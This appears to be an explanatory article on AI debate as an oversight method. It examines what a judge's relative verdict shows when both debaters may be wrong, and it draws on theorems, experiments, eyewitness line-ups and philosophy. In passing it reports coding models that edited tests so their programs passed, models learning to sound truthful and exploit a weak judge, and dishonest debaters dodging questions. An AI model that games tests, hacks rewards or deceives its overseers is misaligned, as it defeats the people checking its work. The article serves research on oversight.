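# AI debate when every debater is wrong: relative verdicts, abstention and absolute checks

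## How an AI debate works and how it is judged

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check. Two AI systems argue before a judge. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, decides which argued better, and the winner gets a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities have since developed it through mathematics and experiments.

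### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Developers train AI models partly by reward. The model produces an answer, a rater scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When people supply the ratings, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to do a backflip. A person may not know how to steer the robot through the movement, but can easily see whether it succeeded.

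That ability disappears on harder tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small decisions, each with several plausible choices. The agent must also follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not computing statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly.

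A rater who cannot tell a sound paper from a plausible one will reward plausibility. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that a model trained by such raters learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Dishonesty learned in one task can also spread to others. Li and colleagues point to coding models that learned to edit the tests so that their programs always passed, and some of these models later behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to coding. In November 2026 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared the human supervisor of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old minding a very tough adult, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The problem is usually called scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate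 feedback during training when the human judges have limited skill and time.

Debate brings in a second AI, as capable as the first, to look for flaws. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Amodei compare the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The jurors know less than either expert but may still see which has the better argument. The paper's own analogy is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move proposed by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is any good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, ask the first copy to answer it, continue to the end of the game, and count the score.

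### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question, which may also ask whether to take some proposed action.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
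5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

One debater wins and the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing", and they would also let a debater win by showing that a question is too hard to settle. Each debater chooses what to defend. Neither is told to lie, and both may give the same answer if they both believe it.

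Unlike a speaker in a human debating competition, who loses marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, an AI debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. This keeps the debate short, because the two sides can go straight to the point on which they most disagree.

The zero-sum reward gives each debater a motive to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, but decided against it because, without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that agree with each other. The rewards don't have to add up to zero, because a constant sum gives the debaters the same incentives. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge for eight separate verdicts on each debate and gave each side a reward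 equal to its share of the votes, so the rewards always added up to one. A debater who won six of the eight votes received 0.75, and the other received 0.25.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

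The exchange ends when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, because a judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

The debate never mentions that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, or that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. A full case for any destination would be a tree of arguments, possible replies and further replies, too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and the path can stand in for the whole because the debaters choose each step to win. Alice raised the passport because it was the most damaging objection to Bali she could find. If Bob can answer it, the judge has some reason to think he could have answered her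 weaker ones. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, since a weak Alice might have overlooked an objection that would have ruled out Bali.

Because a debate takes only one path, neither debater may switch to another. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues would have Bob win, however good Hawaii might be, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They expect the best destination to emerge at the opening. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, Bob can beat any opening answer except the best by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by starting with the best.

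The same economy works for plain facts. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, and a small case shows how it goes. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when in fact there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 26, so at least one of them is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a false part, and after about seven rounds they are down to a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge never counts the primes. It is enough to add small numbers and to notice that 91 is 7 times 13. (A theorem in the same paper extends the idea to a very large class of problems, given ideal debaters.)

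### Why honesty is supposed to win

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy win.

In their first test, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures. When the six pixels were picked at random instead, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits correctly.

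However, debaters who argue in sentences, unlike those who reveal pixels, can make false statements. A dishonest debater may construct an argument with a flaw that neither side can find with any feasible amount of computation. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Where it occurs, the central claim is false, because lying is easier than refuting the lie. Irving and Amodei also conceded in the OpenAI announcement that they could not guarantee that debate would lead to optimal play or correct statements.

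"Optimal play" here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. If the central claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. As a rough argument, suppose Alice's strategy includes a lie. If Bob lets it pass, he could do better by refuting it, and if he refutes it, she could do better by dropping it. Either way, one of them has a reason to change, so the strategies are not in equilibrium. This argument concerns where training ought to end up and leaves open how any particular pair of debaters behaves along the way.

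Developers hope to approach an equilibrium through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself and learns from the results. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which Irving and colleagues consider essential because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had copies of one language model debate questions about short stories and rewarded each speech by the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. The judge's accuracy rose by a modest four percentage points, even though nobody told the debaters or the judge during this training which answers were right.

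### The judge, and the comparison with a lone adviser

Irving and colleagues wanted human judges, but because human time is expensive, they expected a model trained to predict people's verdicts to judge most debates. Many experimenters now use an AI judge that is weaker than the debaters, to stand in for a person judging a system more capable than they are. Having a judge also distinguishes this method from multi-agent "debate", in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

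Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison. Their consultant had to defend the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one the other half, and the judge could ask questions. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a person rates an expert who may be misleading them. The experts in their main experiment were people, many from a university debate team, who had read a story that the judge had not. Judges found the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

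More recent results depend a good deal on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, on scientific and technical subjects that few people know. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may be due to chance. In both of these studies, the experimenters assigned the sides and always gave one debater the correct answer, which the 2018 rules do not guarantee.

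### Verdicts that train and verdicts that decide

Irving and colleagues designed debate for training models. The verdict is a reward meant to shape the model that will answer later questions. After training, users can stop the game at step 2 and take the answer without the argument.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. When a critic, which was a copy of the same model, argued against each solution, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. The critic had to keep to a word limit. In early runs without one, it won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which the judge mistook for good ones.

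A debate can also inform a decision directly, when someone reads the arguments or the verdict and acts on the winning answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging whether claims were true were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, which has no opposing debater. UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an online version of the paper by Buhl and colleagues, contains a stricter plan for papers written by an AI research agent. The developer would hold several debates on each finished paper and use it only if it was judged true in every one. Most everyday use of AI has no opposing debater. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that a person weighing one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

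In training, a mistaken verdict is one bad reward among a great many, and what matters is which habits the verdicts encourage over time. But someone about to act on a verdict needs that particular verdict to be right.

Suppose the traveller plans to book whichever destination wins. Alice raises the passport issue, Bob answers her, and the judge correctly rules that Bali is better than Alaska. But the traveller is recovering from an operation and should not take a long flight anywhere this month. If both destinations are bad choices, the judge has learned only which one is less bad.

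## What a relative verdict shows and what it leaves out

The judge who ranked Bali above Alaska gave a relative verdict, a judgment that one answer is better supported than another. The traveller needed an absolute verdict, a judgment of whether a claim is correct or whether a plan meets a fixed standard, such as being safe for someone who has just had an operation.

If the judge scores each answer by how well the arguments support it, a relative verdict depends only on which score is higher. Bali wins whether the scores are 8 against 6 or 3 against 1. An absolute verdict on Bali depends on Bali's own score, so it would not change if Alice had defended Hawaii, or a week at home, instead of Alaska. Absolute verdicts on both answers sometimes settle the ranking too, since a correct answer beats an incorrect one. But even a ranking the judge is sure of doesn't imply that the higher answer is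 correct.

The 2018 instruction to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing" combines a comparison ("most useful") with an absolute check ("true"). If neither debater has said anything true, neither fits the description, but the rules still require a winner.

### When refuting one answer proves the other

Showing that the loser of a debate is wrong proves the winner right when their claims are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. For example, refuting "the number of primes below 100 is not 25" proves "there are 25 primes below 100". Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false, so refuting one does not prove the other. If Alice says there are 26 primes below 100 and her opponent says there are 27, she can refute 27 with correct arithmetic and still be wrong, because there are 25.

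Refuting B establishes A only when A and B exhaust the possibilities, and the wording of the answers often doesn't reveal whether they do. Irving and colleagues built a website on which two people debate whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, shows a cat or a dog. Those answers are contraries, because a photograph could show a rabbit. They work like contradictories in this game only because every photograph the organisers use shows a cat or a dog. A judge convinced that the photograph doesn't show a dog can therefore conclude that it shows a cat, which wouldn't follow if the photographs came from anywhere on the internet.

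Experimenters' instructions can blur the distinction between contradictory statements, exactly one of which is true, and contrary statements, which can both be false. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters that they would see "two opposing statements", which could mean either kind, and forbade them to concede. This did no harm in their experiment because one statement was always correct. If both had been false, a debater who noticed would still have had to argue for one of them.

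### How probable is the winner?

Suppose that before a debate, the judge assigns a probability of 0.3 to answer A, 0.3 to answer B, and 0.4 to neither being correct. Alice defends A. Her arguments make B ten times less credible but don't help the judge decide whether A is correct or neither answer is.

B's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The three weights now add up to 0.73 instead of 1, so the judge divides each by 0.73 to turn them back into probabilities. A's probability is then 0.3 / 0.73, or about 0.41. If the judge considers only A and B, A's probability is 0.3 / 0.33, or about 0.91.

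| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the debate, if the judge considers only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| B is correct | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Neither is correct | 0.40 | 0.55 | left out |

A has won the debate decisively but is still more likely to be false than true. The probability that neither answer is correct has risen, because the probability B lost is spread across all the remaining possibilities in proportion to how probable each already was.

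A is ten times as probable as B in both calculations. The judge can therefore reach the same relative verdict, with the same confidence, whether the winner is probably wrong or very probably right. The two cases differ because of the 0.4, which came from what the judge believed before the debate.

Further attacks on B would hardly help. If Alice proved B impossible, A would rise only to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. To raise it further, the judge needs evidence about A itself, and the debate can provide some because Bob has been attacking A. Suppose that a true A would always survive his attack and a false A would survive it half the time. If A survives, the judge can halve the weights of both "B" and "neither", since A is false in either case. A then rises to 0.3 / 0.515, or about 0.58. The size of this gain depends on the guess that Bob would have exposed a false A half the time. If A has a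 flaw that Bob can't find or doesn't want to mention, its survival is much weaker evidence that it is true.

### Counting correct winners

The same reasoning applies to a large number of debates. In each one, both answers are correct, exactly one is, or neither is. When both are correct the judge cannot go wrong, and when neither is correct the judge cannot go right. The judge's skill matters only when exactly one is correct. So if the judge always picks a winner,

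P(winner is correct) = P(both correct) + P(exactly one correct) × (judge's accuracy when exactly one is correct).

This is an accounting identity. It holds for any debaters and any judge, and it assumes nothing about how they behave.

Suppose both answers are correct in 10% of debates, exactly one in 60%, and neither in 30%. Suppose also that when exactly one answer is correct, the judge picks it 84% of the time, the accuracy Michael and colleagues found in debates between people where one side always had the correct answer. The judge would then pick a correct answer in only about 60% of debates (0.10 + 0.60 × 0.84).

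A perfect judge would raise this to at most 0.70, which is one minus the share of both-wrong cases, the debates in which no debater defends a correct answer. If the judge stays at 84% but the debaters improve, so that the both-wrong share falls from 30% to 15% and exactly one answer is correct in 75% of debates, the result is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.84, or 0.73, which is higher than with the perfect judge. These shares are invented, and if both-wrong cases were rare, the judge's accuracy would matter far more. But nobody can tell from the judge's accuracy alone whether the judge or the debaters need work.

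### A 3 that must be a 5 or an 8

The pixel experiment of 2018 clearly illustrates the case where both debaters are wrong. Two programs each claimed a digit, then revealed bright pixels from a picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to a classifier. The classifier gave each of the ten digits a raw score, called a logit. The program whose digit had the higher score won, "ignoring the logits for the other 8 classes".

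The honest program won 88.9% of the six-pixel games and 85.2% of the four-pixel games, although the classifier's accuracy on four random pixels was only 48.2%. Ignoring the other eight scores did no harm here because Irving and colleagues had made one program honest in every game, so the true digit was always one of the two that the judge compared.

Suppose a picture shows a 3, but one program claims it is a 5 and the other claims it is an 8. After six pixels, the classifier might score the 3 at 9, the 8 at 4 and the 5 at 1. The program that claimed an 8 would then win. Irving and colleagues did not run such a game, but the outcome follows from their rule, which picks whichever of the two claimed digits scores higher, whatever the picture shows. In this example the classifier gives the correct digit its highest score, but that score does not affect the verdict because neither program claimed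 a 3.

In another version of the experiment, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge picked the digit with the highest of all ten scores, and the liar won if that digit was wrong. The honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could change its story during the game. It is therefore well worth making debaters commit to an answer, but a judge could hold them to their claims and still look at the other eight scores.

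The liar's wins in the original game were a different kind of failure, because the judge had the correct answer available and chose the other one. The liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games, and Irving and Amodei noted that it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. They suspected the restriction to bright pixels, which prevented the honest program from pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have been white. A better judge or better evidence could have corrected these errors. Better ranking won't help with the 3, because the judge who prefers 8 to 5 may already be ranking them perfectly.

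A tie means only that the judge finds two answers equally well supported. This can happen when both are correct, and must happen when the debaters give the same answer and defend it equally well. A debate in which both debaters are wrong can be very one-sided, as in the ten-to-one example, so the judge's confidence in the winner doesn't rule out that both are wrong. If a question has no determinate answer, then there is no correct answer for the debaters to miss. Whether Alaska is more beautiful than Bali may be such a question.

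### Line-ups without the culprit

Psychologists have studied the same flaw in police line-ups, where a witness looks at a suspect among several people the police know to be innocent. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) argued in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* that witnesses tend to choose whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the rest, and someone always does, even when the culprit is absent. Their main evidence was an experiment with 200 witnesses to a staged crime, all of whom knew that the culprit might not be in the line-up. When the culprit was one of the six people shown, 54% of witnesses chose correctly and 21% chose nobody. Other witnesses saw the same line-up with the culprit taken out. If the 54% had recognised the culprit, about 75% of this second group (54% plus 21%) should have chosen nobody. Only 32% did, and the share choosing one particular innocent person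 rose from 13% to 38%.

Two remedies looked very promising. One was to warn witnesses that the culprit might be absent and give them a "none of the above" option. In an early experiment, this cut the proportion of witnesses who picked someone from a line-up without the culprit from 78% to 33%, while 87% of warned witnesses still identified the culprit when the culprit was present. The other was the sequential line-up, in which the witness sees one face at a time and must say yes or no before seeing the next. This was meant to make witnesses compare each face with their memory rather than with the other faces. In its first test, identifications of an innocent suspect fell from 43% to 17%, and correct identifications fell from 58% to 50%.

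Later research was much less favourable. Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, concluded that these reforms had mostly made witnesses more cautious, without making them better at telling the guilty from the innocent. A more cautious witness accuses fewer innocent people but also misses more culprits. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, found that sequential line-ups also made witnesses more cautious, with little or no difference in their underlying ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, found that witnesses told guilty from innocent suspects better when they saw all the faces together, both in a laboratory study of 6,230 people and in a field study with the Houston police. Researchers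 still disagree about whether side-by-side comparison helps, but later evidence has not supported the early case for getting rid of it.

Even the experiment with the missing culprit can be explained another way. Gronlund and colleagues describe a computer model that compares each face with a fixed standard and comes close to reproducing the result. If two faces in the line-up pass the standard, the model chooses the better match, which is usually the culprit. If the culprit is removed, the other face still passes, so the model chooses it. Witnesses may therefore have been making absolute judgements with too low a standard.

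Innocent people remain at risk under either explanation, and line-ups without the culprit are common. Wixted and Mickes estimate that 65% of the Houston line-ups contained an innocent suspect. They used a statistical model because nobody knows for certain who was guilty. Kaesler and colleagues divide the witness's task into deciding whether the culprit is present and, if so, identifying that person. A debate judge who has to name a winner does only the equivalent of the second task.

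### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers know this problem from inference to the best explanation, which means believing the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its available rivals do. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that all the available hypotheses may be false, in which case the winner is only the best of a bad lot. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* illustrates this with a version of van Fraassen's example. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three. That ranking is correct, but they never considered a mouse. On Elliott's (2021) reading of the objection, in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, such a ranking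 supports at most a comparative conclusion.

Peter Lipton, a leading defender of this kind of inference, replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation. Exactly one of the two must be true, so ranking them amounts to an absolute verdict. Dellsén thinks this fails because a negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, "someone broke in" explains what you see, but "nobody broke in" doesn't. If we rank by how well each explains the evidence, almost any explanation beats its negation, including the living cheese hypothesis. This is less of a problem for debate, where an opponent can give reasons to think A is false without offering another explanation.

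Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, defends a stricter version of the inference. A person must first have certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. The owner of the cheese, who has not yet thought of mice, would have to wait. A judge following a similar rule would need to know something about the answers nobody is defending before believing the winner, and a debate confined to A and B may never mention those answers.

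## What the guarantees assume about an honest debater

The mathematical theory of debate mostly avoids the problem of neither debater defending the correct answer by asking yes-or-no questions. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, so one of them must be right. The main theorems prove that this debater can win. Whether it does win depends on the honest-debater condition, the assumption that at least one debater defends a correct answer and can defend it well. A yes-or-no question guarantees that one debater defends the correct answer, but not that this debater can defend it well.

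### What optimal play can achieve

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, which reads the question and the debate and answers yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard of feasibility. The debaters may have unlimited computing power.

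Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and H decides. Alice can force a win on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, if there is something she can say that H will accept whatever Bob replies. Otherwise, Bob has a winning reply to anything she says. Exactly one of these is true, so exactly one debater can force a win. Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula, and the same reasoning applies.

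Longer debates can settle harder questions. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the game has a limited number of turns. The proof takes only two lines because an older result had already shown how to write any PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this kind, and a debate is that formula played as a game.

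Counting primes illustrates how much work debate saves the judge. There are about 10^30 whole numbers below 2^100, and the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly a quadrillion steps to count the primes among them. If Alice and Bob argue as they did over the primes below 100, with Bob challenging one half of the remaining range each round, the judge has to test only one number after 100 rounds.

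To win, Bob must challenge the half of Alice's claim that contains the error. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, with 15 below 50 and 11 above. The 15 is correct, but the 11 should be 10. If Bob challenges the 15, Alice can defend it truthfully until the judge tests a single number and finds that she is right about it. She then wins with a false total. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes optimal play, because Bob had a winning strategy and didn't follow it.

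### Completeness and soundness

The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computing power, so the debater could win by searching through every possibility, which no real AI system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents games in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take just to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge must work efficiently.

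In the simplest of these games, Alice writes out every step of a computation that she says ends in yes. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Some steps may call for human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract means what the client intended. The judge can ask a person about such a step, but each question takes time and money, so the aim is to ask as few as possible. However long the contract is, a person would have to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences.

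The guarantee has two halves. Call the prescribed honest strategies A (for Alice) and B (for Bob).

- **Completeness:** if the right answer is yes, then for every strategy B′ that Bob might use, the debate between A and B′ ends in yes with probability at least c.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is no, then for every strategy A′ that Alice might use, the debate between A′ and B ends in yes with probability at most s.

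Here c is above one half and s is below it. If people always give the same judgement on the same step, c is 1 and s is 0, so the right side always wins. When judgements vary from person to person, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the result with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. They also have to assume that small errors in people's judgements make little difference to the final answer.

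In each half, "for every" applies only to the debater on the wrong side. The debater on the right side has to follow the prescribed strategy, so neither half covers a debate between A′ and B′. For example, if the right answer is no and Bob points to one of Alice's sound steps, the judge checks that step, finds nothing wrong, and accepts a false conclusion.

"Honest" here means carrying out the prescribed strategy, which includes finding the faulty step whenever there is one. A model that sincerely overlooks the fault is not honest in this sense, so two sincere but mistaken models would fail the condition, just as two liars would. The honest debater must also accurately predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this may assume too much of AI systems.

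In another version of the game, Alice proposes a solution, such as a research plan, and then defends it. Completeness here assumes that the honest Alice already has a solution that works. If she proposes a bad plan and Bob exposes it, the judge learns only that this plan fails. There may still be a good plan that she didn't think of.

The newest results reduce how much the judge has to read without relaxing the condition on the honest debater. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to read. For a computation of about a million elementary logical operations, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the operation Bob is disputing and three to check it. The paper's definition still requires only that the honest side "can always force the correct outcome". It doesn't address whether training produces a debater that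 does so. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that agents trained on a related game often settled into degenerate strategies instead.

### Hiring two servers

Computer scientists used competing provers long before anyone applied the idea to AI safety. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe a solution they call refereed delegation. A client with a weak computer hires two or more servers to run a long computation and is guaranteed the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. A later paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype that worked for ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

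The condition is the same as in debate but much easier to meet. An honest server only has to run the program that the client sends, and the client can choose servers from unrelated companies. An AI debater has no program to run that would give it the right answer to an open research question. The two debaters are also often copies of one model, so they are likely to share its mistakes.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the approach to choosing between two predictive models. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and testing any one prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment. The person choosing asks two provers for the experimental results. If the provers disagree about any result, the person runs one of the disputed experiments and then relies on the prover who was right about it. A single experiment is enough if one prover is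 honest. If both provers report the same false result, the person has no dispute to settle and doesn't run that experiment.

Even with an honest prover, this guarantee is relative. In the basic case, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model, and the person can make ε as small as they like. Suppose one model is wrong 40% of the time and the other 50%. If the guarantee holds with ε = 0.05, the chosen model is wrong at most 42% of the time, so it must be the first one. An honest prover helps only with the question being debated, which here is which model is better, so the person still ends up with a model that is wrong 40% of the time.

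Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work even when neither prover is committed to honesty, as long as the provers have opposing goals. One refereed delegation protocol is used commercially with self-interested provers, and their payments give them a reason to be truthful.

### Proofs that hold against any prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find the assumption that one debater is truthful "particularly concerning" and try to do without it. They return to an older method, the single-prover interactive proof, in which a verifier questions one untrusted prover. Soundness means that the verifier will very probably reject a false claim whatever the prover does, so rejecting it doesn't depend on anyone being honest. A true claim still needs a prover who can establish it, but if the prover fails to, the verifier lacks a proof and isn't led to believe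 anything false.

The classical single-prover proofs work only for computations with a complete mathematical description, so they fail when some steps require human judgement. Debate attracted theorists because it doesn't have this limitation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can efficiently handle all computations that involve human judgement. If the final answer depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

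They therefore look for special cases. One is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. Suppose a result rests on 10,000 judgements and would change only if more than 1% of them were wrong. To change it, a prover would have to falsify more than 100 judgements, and a verifier who checked 300 at random would miss all the false ones only about 5% of the time. The actual protocols are more complicated, because the prover could also lie about which judgements the computation calls for. In the other case, the judgements, or the entries in a database, follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula, and the verifier needs to check only one value. Some of these protocols are secure only against provers with limited computing power.

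Robustness is a demanding assumption. Chen and colleagues use the example of training a model to write legal contracts, which they take from the doubly-efficient debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts because tiny errors in them can be disastrous, such as misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one clause in 10,000 is wrong, 300 random checks will miss it 97% of the time. Asking several people about each clause, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would reduce the raters' own mistakes, but the checks would be no more likely to include the bad clause. Random checks therefore work only where no single error matters very much, while debate can deal with a single fatal clause if the opponent is competent enough to find it.

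### When the answers are open-ended

The theorems about debate concern questions with two possible answers, but the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed for practical use let each debater give any answer, so the debaters could both be wrong.

A version of the prime-counting game shows this. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100 and Bob says 27. Both have wrongly counted 51, which is 3 times 17, and Bob has also wrongly counted 91. They compare their counts for each half of the range and keep dividing whichever part they disagree about. They agree on the numbers below 50 and on seven primes from 50 to 74, although there are only six, so they turn to the numbers from 75 to 99. When they reach 91, Alice says it isn't prime, the judge confirms this, and she wins with 26. Every check was correct, but the judge never checked 51 because neither debater disputed it.

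If the question had been "Are there 26 primes below 100?", Bob would have had to argue for no, and he could have won by leading Alice to 51. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a standard technique turns many open-ended problems into a series of yes-or-no questions, each with a correct side. The judge could hold one debate on whether there are at least 50 primes below 100, then another on whether there are at least 25, and would find the exact number after about seven debates. But the technique needs a precisely defined problem, and it is much less clear how to break up "What should our energy policy be?" The technique also wouldn't help if Bob believed that 51 was prime, because he wouldn't know how to win even when he had the correct side.

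### How experimenters supplied the correct answer

Experimenters usually meet the first part of the honest-debater condition by choosing the answers themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early example from late 2019, in which human debaters argued in writing about short but tricky physics problems. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Judges were told in the rules that exactly one of the players was trying to be helpful and make true claims.

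That instruction rules out both debaters being wrong. If it is true, a judge who finds one argument false can safely accept the other. One of the team's questions was whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. If one debater had argued that it rises and the other that it goes down, a judge who trusted the instruction would still have been certain that one of them was right.

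In the early free-form debates, having an honest debater was not enough for judges to reliably find the correct answer, even when they were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules, including cross-examination, in which a debater can question a separate copy of the opponent and show the judge any inconsistency.

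Later experimenters mostly used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues took their science-fiction stories from it. For each question, they kept the correct answer and, of the three wrong ones, the one that earlier readers had found most tempting. Judges in this experiment were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges sometimes chose the wrong answer even though one debater was defending the correct one. In 46% of these mistakes, or about 7% of all debates, that debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the mistakes, the judge ended the debate too soon. Michael and colleagues expect stronger debaters to miss less, which is plausible, but their trial with GPT-4 as the debater found no difference between debate and consultancy.

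In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters on similar questions, again pairing the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one.

| Judges | Without help | After a consultancy | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

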